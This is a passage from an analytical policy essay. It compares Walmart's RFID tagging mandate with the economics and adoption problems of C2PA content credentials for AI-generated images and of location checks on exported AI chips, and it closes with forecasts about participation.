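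Texas Instruments spent 18 months on research while equipment prices fell, then tagged only the shipments going to Walmart, and complied for under half a million dollars. Tom Shields, who ran the project, called the result a "return on relationship", meaning the company had kept an important customer happy. That reasoning works only if the customer is important enough. A small supplier faced $15,000 to $20,000 for tags, readers and basic software, not counting planning or training, and the Forrester analyst Roy Wildeman said most suppliers would rather risk "not being the perfect trading partner".

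Walmart tried to give suppliers something back by posting their tag readings on its supplier website. The readings tracked each carton from its arrival at the distribution centre to the empty box's disposal in the store's compactor. Thomas Ryan, a consultant writing in Packaging World's *Wal-Mart's RFID program*, suggested that suppliers could use the readings to challenge Walmart's claims of short deliveries or to see whether a promotion had reached the shop floor, but he named no supplier that had measured a gain.

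### When a price can repay the supplier

If tags save the retailer more than they cost the supplier, the obvious remedy is for the supplier to raise its prices. *Item-Level RFID in the Retail Supply Chain* (Gaukler, Seifert and Hausman, 2007) uses a mathematical model with one manufacturer and one retailer to determine when this works.

In the model, the retailer orders stock once, at the start of a season, without knowing how many shoppers will come. Staff then move the stock from the back room to the shelf. The key quantity, θ, is the chance that a shopper finds the product on the shelf when the store has it in stock. Gaukler and colleagues set θ at 1 for a store with item tags and suggest about 0.9 for a store without them, in line with published estimates of 90 to 93 per cent. Tagging one unit costs *t*, including the labour of attaching the tag.

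Fuller shelves raise sales, but a more expensive tag reduces the profit on each unit, so the retailer orders less. The break-even tag cost is the value of *t* at which expected profit is the same with and without tags. One of the paper's examples is a product that sells for $7, costs $2.50 to make and is worthless if unsold, with average demand of 30 units and a standard deviation of 15. With θ at 0.9, the two companies' joint profit works out to about $83 without tags and $96 with free ones. Each cent added to the cost of tagging reduces profit by about 34 cents, because the retailer orders about 34 units. A tagging cost of about 36 cents a unit therefore cancels the $12.40 advantage. The model leaves out the fixed cost of readers and software, so a real store would need a cheaper tag to break even.

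Who should pay depends on who sets the wholesale price. If the manufacturer sets it, the formal split of the tag cost makes no difference. If a tag costs 10 cents, the manufacturer can buy it and charge 10 cents more, or the retailer can buy it and pay the old wholesale price, and the retailer's cost per unit is the same either way. But the manufacturer ends up slightly worse off than without tags. The retailer orders fewer units as tagging gets more expensive, and the manufacturer gains nothing from fuller shelves because the retailer's single order does not depend on θ. Gaukler and colleagues suggest correcting the retailer's orders with a buy-back contract, under which the manufacturer takes back unsold stock.

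Walmart's case was the reverse, since a dominant retailer sets the wholesale price and can refuse an increase. The split then depends on how much profit the manufacturer will give up before it stops supplying. Suppose it earns 20 cents a unit, would stop supplying below 15 cents, and has to add a 10-cent tag. It will pay 5 cents of that, and the retailer has to pay the other 5. If the manufacturer could earn the full 20 cents by selling to someone else, the retailer would have to pay for the whole tag. By 2006 many suppliers had noticed that other retailers no longer asked for tags, which gave them less reason to accept a lower profit from Walmart.

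Among later models, *Coordinating the retail supply chain with item‐level RFID and excess inventory* considers a supplier reluctant to adopt tags, and finds that a contract sharing both revenue and costs works considerably better than a wholesale price alone. Ustundag and Kilinc's *RFID in supply chain* calculates separate returns for a manufacturer, a distributor and a retailer, and examines how sharing the tag cost changes each return. None of these contracts helps if the tag costs more than everyone's combined gains.

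Eventually nobody in the clothing trade needed a special contract for tagging. Auburn RFID Lab's *Who Pays for Retail RFID Tagging?* (2016) argues that the cost ends up in the price of the garment whoever buys the tag. The lab reported that brands typically begin tagging everything once 35 to 40 per cent of their items go to retailers that use tags, because separating tagged from untagged stock is not worth the effort. If the brands were minimising cost, separating a garment must have cost them roughly one and a half to two times as much as tagging it. When the lab's staff went to help one store start tagging denim, they found that its entire stock of men's dress slacks already carried tags, months before the retailer had planned to ask for them.

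### A supplier with ten million cases

Walmart's first phase covered only a few of its distribution centres, which made the finances of tagging much worse for suppliers. Suppose a supplier ships 10 million cases a year, of which 5 per cent, or 500,000, go to centres that read tags. Each case sells for $36 in the shop. The retailer pays the supplier $27 and keeps $9, and the supplier earns $6 after production costs. These margins are assumptions, but the tag prices and shelf figures are published.

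With θ at 0.9, the shop loses a tenth of its possible sales to empty shelves. University of Arkansas researchers found 16 per cent fewer empty shelves in Walmart's tagged stores. Cutting those lost sales by 16 per cent recovers 1.6 per cent of possible sales, or about 8,900 extra cases a year. The retailer gains $80,000 from them and the supplier $53,000.

| Price of a tag | Cost of tagging 500,000 cases | Supplier's net result | Both companies' net result | Cost of tagging all 10 million |
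|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents (Forrester's planning price) | $200,000 | −$147,000 | −$67,000 | $4 million |
| 20 cents (2005) | $100,000 | −$47,000 | +$33,000 | $2 million |
| 5 cents (2022) | $25,000 | +$28,000 | +$108,000 | $500,000 |

The supplier breaks even when a tag costs 10.7 cents, which is about $53,000 divided by 500,000 cases. The two companies together break even at 26.7 cents. Between those prices, the supplier loses money on tagging but the companies gain overall, so a higher wholesale price can make it worthwhile for both. If a tag costs 20 cents, adding 9.3 cents to the price of a $27 case lets the supplier break even and leaves the retailer $33,000 ahead. If a tag costs 40 cents, the supplier needs about 29 cents more per case but the retailer gains only 16 cents, so no wholesale price lets both break even.

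The example favors tagging in three ways. It leaves out the cost of the supplier's equipment and of Walmart's readers. If the supplier's equipment cost $200,000, about the top of the range that half of Incucomm's suppliers spent, and lasted five years, the supplier's break-even price would fall to 2.7 cents a tag. The example also counts every recovered sale as an extra sale for the shop, although many shoppers who find an empty shelf buy another brand. If half of them do, the retailer's gain falls to $40,000. The supplier still gains the full $53,000, because those shoppers would not otherwise have bought its product. At 20 cents a tag, the two together would then lose $7,000.

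The last column of the table matters most to a supplier that cannot cheaply separate Walmart's cartons from the others. If it tags all 10 million cartons, the two companies together break even at 1.3 cents a tag, well below even the 2022 price. With 5-cent tags on every carton, readers must cover about 19 per cent of them before the companies gain anything. A retailer that equips one distribution centre in forty is therefore asking its suppliers to pay for mostly unread tags. Penalties do not change this calculation much unless they exceed the cost of tagging. A supplier facing the 12-cent fee that Sam's Club set in 2009 could pay it whenever tagging a pallet cost more.

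### Signing media

A signed manifest has almost none of the cost that dominated Forrester's model, because software can make another signature for next to nothing. If a manifest takes 100 kilobytes and cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing manifests for a billion pictures would cost about $2,000 a month. The larger costs are fixed ones, for changing software and procedures, and the companies that pay them are not the ones that gain.

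| Party | What it pays for | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of an image generator | Certificate, safe storage of the secret key, C2PA's vetting, a watermark if it uses one | Legal compliance in the European Union |
| Publisher | Second certificate, changes to its publishing system, staff time to replace old manifests | Proof that a picture under its name is its own |
| Platform | Checks at upload, labels, software that keeps the manifest when it re-encodes a file | Some trust from users and advertisers |
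| Operator of a soft-binding registry | Storage and searches, which grow with the number of files | Whatever fee it can charge |
| Viewer | A moment's attention, or the effort of using a checking tool | Less risk of being deceived |

The maker of a generator could pass the cost of labeling on in the subscription price, as the manufacturer does in Gaukler's model. But its customer, say a designer who needs a picture for an advertisement, gains nothing from a label and may prefer not to have one. The benefit goes mainly to strangers who see the picture later. They have no contract with the maker and so cannot share the cost through a wholesale price, but the European Union's marking duty requires the maker to label the picture anyway.

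A platform pays for work that mostly benefits others. For example, adding a 100-kilobyte manifest to every copy of a 200-kilobyte picture would raise the platform's traffic for that picture by half, although few viewers would ever check the manifest. LinkedIn avoids the extra traffic by leaving the manifest out of the copy it displays.

Publishers have the strongest reason to pay. A news agency that signs its own photographs pays the cost and gains when readers can tell its pictures from forgeries, so it resembles Daisy Brand more than the suppliers who tagged only to please Walmart. Its gain still depends on platforms it does not control. Companies that both sign content and show it to viewers have fewer such problems. Google, for example, makes an image generator and runs YouTube, so it can weigh the cost of signing against the benefit to its own viewers, much as American Apparel could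 tag clothes for its own shops.

With soft bindings, a registry search can match a picture to the wrong manifest. The false label then harms the person who posted the picture, and the registry's operator may never hear of it. A rule that requires registries therefore needs to specify who corrects such errors and who pays for the staff to do so.

### Checking chips

Checking an AI chip costs little compared with the chip itself. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. That is at least $35,000 per chip.

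Published estimates of the cost of checking differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | Ten more staff at BIS | $12 million over 2026–2031 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), early paper | Set-up and several years' maintenance of a software-only ping system | Under $1 million in total |
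| IAPS, later estimate | 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |

The two IAPS figures are hard to reconcile. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the lower one, and Transformer reported the higher. The number of servers explains part of the gap. CSET's range is 39 to 500 servers, according to the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). At $25,000 a year each, 39 servers would cost $975,000 a year, which is still more than $1 million over several years. Borrowed machines could explain the rest, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service. An undated guide, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites one experiment that used 80 landmarks to locate machines in Europe to within 100 kilometres and another that used 450 in the United States. At the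 same price, those networks would cost $2 million and about $11 million a year.

Even the most expensive network, at $12.5 million a year, would cost $12.50 per chip if spread over a million exported chips. That is less than 0.04 per cent of a chip's price, whereas a 20-cent tag was 0.7 per cent of the price of a $27 case of groceries.

Other companies have work to do as well. Under the undated guide's plan, the chip designer gives each chip a certificate during manufacture and secures the software that answers the pings. The owner, usually a cloud company, has to open its firewall to the landmarks and run the exchange on an ordinary processor, because most AI chips cannot handle it alone. Anyone who resells a chip or takes it out of service must report this. Server builders and distributors would have little to install, but each sale would mean another change to the record. *Should We Track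 AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) notes that a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This supports choosing pings over routine inspection, but it does not establish that either is worth the money. CSET describes the cost of location checks as "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers. Someone would still have to pay that third party.

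The official estimate covers little of this. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes ten extra employees at BIS, at $240,000 a year each, to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. It excludes the cost of a landmark network and the cost to exporters of meeting new licence conditions. Exporters have no presumption of getting a licence, so federal law does not count licence conditions as mandates on business. The only private mandate CBO counts is a duty on companies without licences to answer the department's questions, which it expects to cost less than the threshold of $214 million a year. The $12 million estimate for the bill therefore leaves out most of the costs to industry.

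The amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would partly address this gap by directing the Commerce Secretary to analyse the potential costs of the checks, consult companies and recommend feasible, cost-effective mechanisms.

Industry groups object to costs that the table leaves out. In July 2025 several of them, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, told a House committee that the tracking requirements could "come at too great a cost" without achieving their goals. In March 2026 the association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". The CAIS Action Fund notes that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and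 calls it circular to demand proof at global scale before any deployment. I think the supporters have the better case on feasibility. Their case is stronger now that Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, a requirement reported in IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

The objection about competitiveness is harder to dismiss. Trade associations fear that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report their location and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would increase exports, because the government could then allow sales to countries it now restricts for fear of smuggling. If so, higher sales would repay exporters for the cost of the checks. But CBO expects BIS to deny more licences under the bill, so the Fund's argument depends on a change in licensing policy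 that the bill does not guarantee.

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute warns of a security risk. Pings would rely on the protected part of the chip that proves its identity and shields customers' data, and he argues that adding a network path there would give attackers a way in. The landmark servers would be a target too. The CAIS Action Fund answers that chips already use this feature to prove their identity to remote parties, so a location check would only extend it. That weakens Dalton's claim that the change would defeat the feature's purpose. But the new code would run on every exported chip and could still have a fault, and none of the cost estimates includes that risk.

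Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* questions the benefit instead. A chip that stays in Singapore may still serve a Chinese customer over the internet, so its location alone reveals little about who uses it. The Commerce Department appears to share the concern, since it announced a rule on remote access in November 2026. Remote access makes location checks less valuable, but they are still useful because smugglers ship chips in very large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

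Preventing a small part of the smuggling would cover the cost of the network. At $35,000 a chip, the most expensive version costs as much each year as about 350 chips, or 0.25% of the 140,000 that smugglers moved in 2024. The market price is only a rough guide, since the government cares about what China could do with the chips, but it suggests that the checks would have to stop only a little smuggling to justify their cost.

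The American public, not the companies, receives this gain. A chip designer with as much market power as Nvidia can pass the cost of checking on to server builders and cloud companies, so Gaukler's result suggests that the formal split among them matters little. None of them has a customer who will pay extra for a chip that cannot be smuggled. Some may even lose money if smuggling stops. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable, according to the CAIS Action Fund. A seller would lose those sales unless it could sell the same chips to someone else, which is likely while demand exceeds supply and less likely afterwards.

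### What the retail record predicts

Retail suppliers met Walmart's order as cheaply as they could, and the makers of image generators will probably do the same. Signing a file costs them almost nothing, so most should comply with the European rule quickly. They have much less reason to spend money on helping a manifest survive after they release the file. Publishers and companies that own both a generator and a platform will probably be the first to make progress on that. Other platforms are likely to choose labels that cost them little, unless a law gives them a duty of their own or somebody pays them to keep the manifest attached.

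Retail experience suggests that the price of the technology will not decide the outcome for chips. If the Commerce Department lets companies choose their method, many will probably prefer an owner's statement or their own tracking software to outside inspection or pings, the only two of these that CSET currently considers adequate. The department can prevent this by setting a standard that the cheap methods must meet.

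The Defense Department's tagging rule is a closer precedent for how long a chip law might last. Its contractors also had little to gain from the tags, and compliance was uneven, but the rule lasted 17 years because it was part of their contracts. A chip law could likewise last without benefiting the companies that have to comply. Companies would have a stronger reason to make it work if BIS gave faster or larger licences to buyers whose chips pass the checks, which would compensate them much as a higher wholesale price compensates a supplier.

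## Count the parties that must act before the tag is useful

A supplier that tags a carton gains nothing until a warehouse has a reader, and a warehouse that buys a reader gains little until most of its cartons carry tags. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that each participant's benefit depends on how many others join. Each party pays at once but benefits only after enough others have acted, so each has a reason to wait.

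The number of parties that must act depends on whether people want to learn from a tag's presence or its absence. A viewer can learn from the label on one AI picture even if no other picture on the site has one. But a missing tag or manifest is informative only if nearly everything that should have one does. If only some suppliers tag their cartons, one that the tag reader misses may never have had a tag, so somebody has to walk over and look. Randy Sweeney, a founding member of the MIT research centre behind the tags' numbering system, told Schuman in 2006 that many companies' plans for the technology assumed perfect accuracy and the tracking of every item. He said the companies still did not know how to tag a great number of their products.

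### How far Walmart's order reached

By 2007, about 600 suppliers, or 1 per cent of the total, had joined Walmart's programme. They included the largest suppliers, so their share of the goods was much higher, but they tagged only part of what they shipped. Five of Walmart's 130 distribution centres, about 4 per cent, had readers.

For a supplier, these shortfalls multiplied. If it sold a fifth of its output to Walmart, spread evenly over the 130 centres, then a fifth of 5/130, or about 0.8 per cent of its output, passed a tag reader. With the 12 centres that Walmart had planned, the share would have been 1.8 per cent, and with readers in all 130 it would still have been only 20 per cent. The Auburn lab's threshold for tagging everything is 35 to 40 per cent of a brand's items, and it must have been higher in 2005, when tags cost several times as much. For the supplier to reach it, other chains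 that together bought at least as much as Walmart would have had to read tags too.

Below the threshold, a supplier runs two lines. Cartons for the five centres go past a labelling station, the rest skip it, and the supplier has to keep the two stocks apart. Walmart's staff also had to use two systems, tags and barcodes, because 99 per cent of suppliers were outside the programme.

The other chains went quiet in the summer of 2005, which mattered because a typical supplier needed their orders to reach the point where tagging everything was cheaper than sorting. Sarah Shah, an analyst at ABI Research, told Schuman that suppliers soon noticed hesitation at Walmart as well.

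The small numbers also make the programme's results hard to judge. In May 2007 Rollin Ford claimed a 30 per cent improvement in out-of-stock rates at the stores with readers. Across the company, inventory grew by 9 per cent in the first quarter and sales by 5.6 per cent. The goal was for inventory to grow half as fast as sales. Baseline reported that the lack of obvious gains had raised questions about whether to delay the programme. With only five distribution centres taking part, the company totals could hardly have shown a gain even if Ford was right.

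Walmart responded by no longer equipping distribution centres and instead putting readers in the stores supplied by the five it had already equipped. That was sensible. If 5 per cent of cartons carry tags and 5 per cent of buildings have readers, and both are scattered at random, only one carton in 400 has a tag that gets read. Sending all the tagged cartons to buildings with readers raises that to one in 20 without adding tags or readers.

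A rule's designer can take this further by asking for the smallest group that could make a tag useful on its own.

| What somebody wants to know | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Which sizes of jeans are on the shelf | The shop alone, if it attaches the tags itself |
| Where a carton went missing on its way to a store | Supplier, distribution centre, store |
| Whether a picture on a platform came from an AI generator | Maker of the generator, platform, and the maker of any editing program used in between |
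| Whether a news photograph is genuine | Camera maker, maker of the editing program, publisher, and the reader's platform or browser |
| Whether an exported chip is still in Malaysia | Chip designer, owner, operator of the check |

In 2009, Bloomingdale's could tag nearly everything in one Manhattan store and count the stock the same week, without waiting for a supplier, a haulier or a rival to act first. Item tagging gave shops better information than pallet tagging, but people who compare the two programmes tend to overlook that it also depended on fewer parties.

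### A chain of four links

When several parties must act in sequence, the share of tags that reach the end is the product of the shares that get through each step. In an invented but plausible example, generators mark 90 per cent of AI pictures, editing programs keep 80 per cent of the marks, platforms keep 50 per cent of the marks that reach them, and apps display 50 per cent of those the platforms kept. Viewers then see a mark on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the pictures, or 18 per cent, even though no step loses more than half.

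| Link | Share now | Viewer sees, if this link gains ten points | Viewer sees, if this link becomes perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators mark | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Editors keep | 80% | 20.3% | 22.5% |
| Platforms keep | 50% | 21.6% | 36% |
| Apps display | 50% | 21.6% | 36% |

The share of tags that viewers see is the product of the rates at every link, so an extra point adds most at the weakest link. Ten more points from the platforms add 3.6 points to that share, compared with 2 for ten more from the generators. If generators and editors both became perfect, viewers would see 25 per cent of tags, compared with 72 per cent if platforms and apps did. A law that binds only the makers of generators therefore acts on the link with the least room to improve.

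The multiplication assumes that the links are independent, but often they aren't, because a platform usually writes its own app. Viewers see 36 per cent of the marks if the half of platforms that keep them are the same ones whose apps display them, and none if the two halves don't overlap. The same average rates can give any result between zero and 36 per cent. A survey that reports only how many companies have adopted a standard doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is better to follow actual files through the whole chain.

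Measuring the chain also requires choosing an audience, because people who view a picture on LinkedIn get the label but people who download it from there do not.

### Who has joined Content Credentials

The media chain looks nearly complete if judged by membership. The Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, has more than 6,000 members, according to its *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reports that Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022 and that Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Panasonic joined the standard's governing body in 2025. Google's Pixel 10 phone and Sony's PXW-Z300 professional video camera both came out that year with support for signed records. OpenAI and Google sign the images their generators make. TikTok is the most recent large addition, and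 C2PA announced its seat on the steering committee on 28 July 2026.

Joining commits a company to very little. Meta sits on the same steering committee, but its Meta AI generator labels pictures as AI-made in ordinary photo metadata, the text fields long used for captions and credits, rather than in a C2PA manifest. Samsung adopted Content Credentials for its Galaxy S25 phones but attached them only to pictures with AI edits, so ordinary photographs carried no record. PetaPixel called that approach backward because the credentials' original purpose was to prove that a photograph was real.

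PetaPixel's writer asked every camera manufacturer why progress was so slow. Many were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. J.C. Penney reasoned the same way when it left the hard work of 2005 to Walmart and Target. The writer also spent two weeks using a browser extension from the software company Digimarc that displays a picture's signed history. The extension was mostly useless because hardly any photographs online had one.

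### What happens to labelled files on platforms

The best test of the whole chain is *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit published on 18 March 2026 by Indicator, an online publication about digital deception. The audit checked whether Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube labelled content from OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's generators. The IPTC has published the main results with its own explanation of them.

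| Generator | Where it records that the picture came from AI | Platforms that labelled it | Platforms that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest, in a simple form | LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, every time | Probably Instagram |
| Google Gemini | C2PA manifest, in a more complex form | LinkedIn, every time | Pinterest, and probably Instagram |
| Meta AI | Ordinary photo metadata | Pinterest, and Instagram for some images | LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube |

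The entries for Instagram and the C2PA manifests rest on the IPTC's inference that Instagram reads only the ordinary metadata, but the pattern does not depend on them. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, and each handled only two of the three generators. Each of the five platforms therefore failed with at least one generator, which makes at least five failures among the 15 pairs.

These were also the easy cases, because all three companies mark their files and nobody was trying to hide anything. Indicator notes that people who want to deceive can use tools that add no mark. With those tools, the first step in the chain fails, so the whole chain fails.

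Most of the failures seem to come from incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google follow different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest can interpret only the simpler one. LinkedIn reads manifests but ignores the ordinary metadata. The IPTC recommends that every generator write the statement in both the manifest and the ordinary metadata. Pinterest would then presumably recognize Google's pictures from the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn would find a manifest in Meta's. By the arithmetic of the chain, platforms are the link to improve, and here three makers of generators could improve it with a small change to their own software. The IPTC's advice is good, though the IPTC promotes both formats and so has a stake in it.

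Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement the standard tomorrow and lack only the will. YouTube's perfect score on OpenAI's files supports his claim, at least for YouTube. In October 2025, Indicator ran an earlier audit on hundreds of synthetic images and videos and found that platforms frequently failed to label them. Claire Wardle, who studies communications at Cornell University, concluded that regulators need regular audits and cannot assume that a feature works because a company has launched it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on the standard, conceded that "display on platforms is inconsistent".

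A viewer who gets no label can try to check the content herself, but this step is unreliable too. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen companies and found them for six.

Patchy labels may do some harm. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus-University Weimar, told Indicator that inconsistent and incomplete labelling could affect trust in unexpected ways. People who often see AI labels may start to assume that unlabelled pictures are photographs. On Pinterest in March, they would have trusted Gemini's pictures and doubted OpenAI's.

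### Fifteen manifests in 6,845 images

Adoption is much lower for news photographs. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a count by Metawatch, a tool that fetches images from websites and checks each one for a manifest. Of 6,845 images, 15 had one, or 0.22 per cent. Four crawls between 19 May and 1 July 2026 found 4, 5, 15 and 15 manifests. The sites with manifests include the *Kathmandu Post*, the *Astana Times* and Japan's Livedoor News, so the sample seems to be mainly news sites in many countries. It is not a random sample of the web and does not measure social media.

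With a count as small as 15, chance alone could have produced eight or 25. Four of the 15 came from the IPTC's own website, and without them the share is 0.16 per cent.

OpenAI had signed six of the images, the IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None had a camera maker's signature as the latest on the file, although the usual example for this standard is a photographer at the scene with a signing camera. Up to three of the images could have started that way, because a news agency that edits in Adobe's software would replace the camera's signature with Adobe's.

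Publishers' systems can remove manifests when they resize a picture, which accounts for some of the missing ones but probably not most. If half of these images had started with a manifest, the systems would have had to remove more than 99.5 per cent of those manifests to leave 15. More likely, very few of the pictures ever had one. Of the 15 that survived, 13 passed every check, one had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate.

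The IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will one day be a warning, and these figures show how far off that is. Suppose that forgers never manage to attach a camera's manifest, which is generous to the scheme. If a share *c* of genuine photographs reaches the viewer with a manifest, then finding none multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1/(1 − *c*). At 0.22 per cent the multiplier is 1.002, which is negligible. At 50 per cent it is 2, so a picture that looked 10 per cent likely to be fake becomes about 18 per cent likely. At 90 per cent it is 10, and the same picture becomes more likely fake than not. A missing manifest is therefore strong evidence only when nearly all genuine photographs reach the viewer with one.

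PetaPixel wants a world in which nobody trusts an untagged picture. That world lies in that last stretch, and equipment will be slow to get there. If half of all new phones signed every photograph from tomorrow, and people kept each phone for four years, an eighth of the phones in use would sign photographs after one year and half would after four. An AI image generator can start signing everything it makes with one software release.

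### Nvidia's order to its buyers

Chips start from a better position because very few companies design them and Nvidia dominates the market. But Nvidia has to go through intermediaries to reach many of the companies that handle its chips after the first sale.

When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, it described the tool as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and stressed that its chips contained no hardware tracking. Nvidia then made the tool mandatory in two steps. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia learned that they had to register with it to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use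 Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings on temperature, power use and faults to a service that Nvidia runs. Once a day, or on demand, it also collects measurements that the chip signs with its own key, and Nvidia's servers compare these with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. The agent cannot change anything on the machine, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can inspect it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the operator can use the records to show BIS auditors which chips it has and where. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

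The figure of 100,000 is smaller than it sounds. Aolani, a Singapore-founded neocloud, expects to have more than 48,000 Nvidia chips after an expansion in early 2027, according to a company announcement that LiveNews.co.nz (2026) published, *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure*. Two companies of that size would account for nearly all of the 100,000. Nvidia's own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of chips. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the computing power smuggled to China, measured in H100 equivalents, is almost three times the 100,000 figure.

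Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists what the announcement leaves out. Nvidia gave no start date, no list of covered chip models, and no total for its chips in the field, so nobody can work out what share the 100,000 GPUs represent. It also did not say what will happen to an operator that declines, or whether BIS will see the data outside an audit.

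The design has two other gaps. The signed daily check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the agent can report readings, but the chip does not authenticate itself. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so it misses universities that buy chips to divert them. It also misses shell companies, unless they registered as neoclouds to get the chips.

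Coverage matters more for chips than for pictures because a smuggler will not run the reporting agent, so a diverted chip can be detected only by its failure to report. Suppose the United States has licensed a million chips for export and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them.

| Lawful chips that report | Chips that don't report | Share of those that smugglers diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 901,000 | 1.1% |
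| 90% | 109,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 19,900 | 50% |

When 10 per cent of chips report, an inspector who picks a non-reporting chip at random has one chance in 90 of finding a diverted one. At 99 per cent, she has an even chance. Going from 90 to 99 per cent improves her odds more than going from zero to 90. A requirement that brings in only the neoclouds, even all of them, would probably leave her in the upper part of the table, where the odds are low, but it would still help because it takes the largest honest owners off the list of places to look.

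### Nvidia's leverage and Walmart's

Walmart was its suppliers' biggest customer, but it needed them too. It could hardly stop selling the best-known brands of detergent because the cartons had no tags, and the suppliers came to understand this. Nvidia is in a stronger position, because buyers want more of its chips than they can get. It now makes neoclouds hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips, and it can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information. It has also offered neoclouds purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion, which take effect only with its approval. Nvidia can also stop deliveries to a whole region by instructing a few firms, which no retailer could have done in 2005. In November it told Dell, Supermicro and other server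 makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, as Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

The buyers' reaction fits this. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. He complained to Martin that honest, fully vetted customers now face a new layer of compliance. But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help them get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". Walmart's suppliers seldom had a comparable reward for tagging.

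Nvidia's power over its buyers has limits that Walmart's power over its suppliers did not. Walmart bought from the same suppliers every week, so it could keep checking their cartons and complain about earlier ones. Nvidia sells each chip once, and its power over the owner afterwards depends on the owner wanting more chips, as a growing neocloud does but a firm that plans to disappear does not. Owners can also resell the chips. After the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access, thousands of B300 chips that buyers had meant for Chinese customers came onto the resale market, according to Faisal. The new buyers do not need Nvidia's approval, and Nvidia may not learn who they are.

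The companies' motives also differ. Walmart wanted the readings for its own shelves, whereas Nvidia has no commercial use for knowing that a customer's chips have moved to Shenzhen. Stanciuc notes, citing Bloomberg, that Nvidia used to oppose tighter controls. It announced the requirement three days before Jensen Huang appeared at the Senate hearing, which makes the requirement look like a response to pressure from Washington.

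### Where participation is likely to grow

The retail record suggests that labeling of AI-made pictures will progress quickly where only two willing companies need to act. The big generators already sign their pictures, several platforms already label them, and the failures in Indicator's test came mostly from mismatched formats, which engineers can fix. If Indicator repeats the test in 2027, pictures from generators that write their statement in both formats should be labeled on most of the five platforms. Labels will stay rare on pictures that pass through several programs first and on pictures from tools that add no mark.

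Signed news photographs need at least four parties to act, most of whom are waiting for one another, so they resemble Walmart's pallets more than its jeans. Metawatch's figure of 0.22 per cent will probably rise, but it would have to rise more than two-hundredfold before a missing manifest doubled the odds that a photograph was fake. Progress is most likely inside single organisations, such as an agency that buys the cameras, controls the editing and publishes on its own site.

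Nvidia will probably enrol most of the large foreign neoclouds within a year of setting a start date, because they want its next chips, and the total number of enrolled chips should pass several hundred thousand. Smugglers will probably shift towards buyers the requirement misses, such as universities, small distributors and the resale market. The most important figure is therefore the share of all exported chips that report, which Nvidia has not published. If it stays well short of 90 per cent, inspectors will still be searching mostly among honest owners. If chips become plentiful or Congress loses interest before a law binds every maker, the requirement could fade without any announcement, as the retail orders did.

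## Test whether the tag can be read reliably

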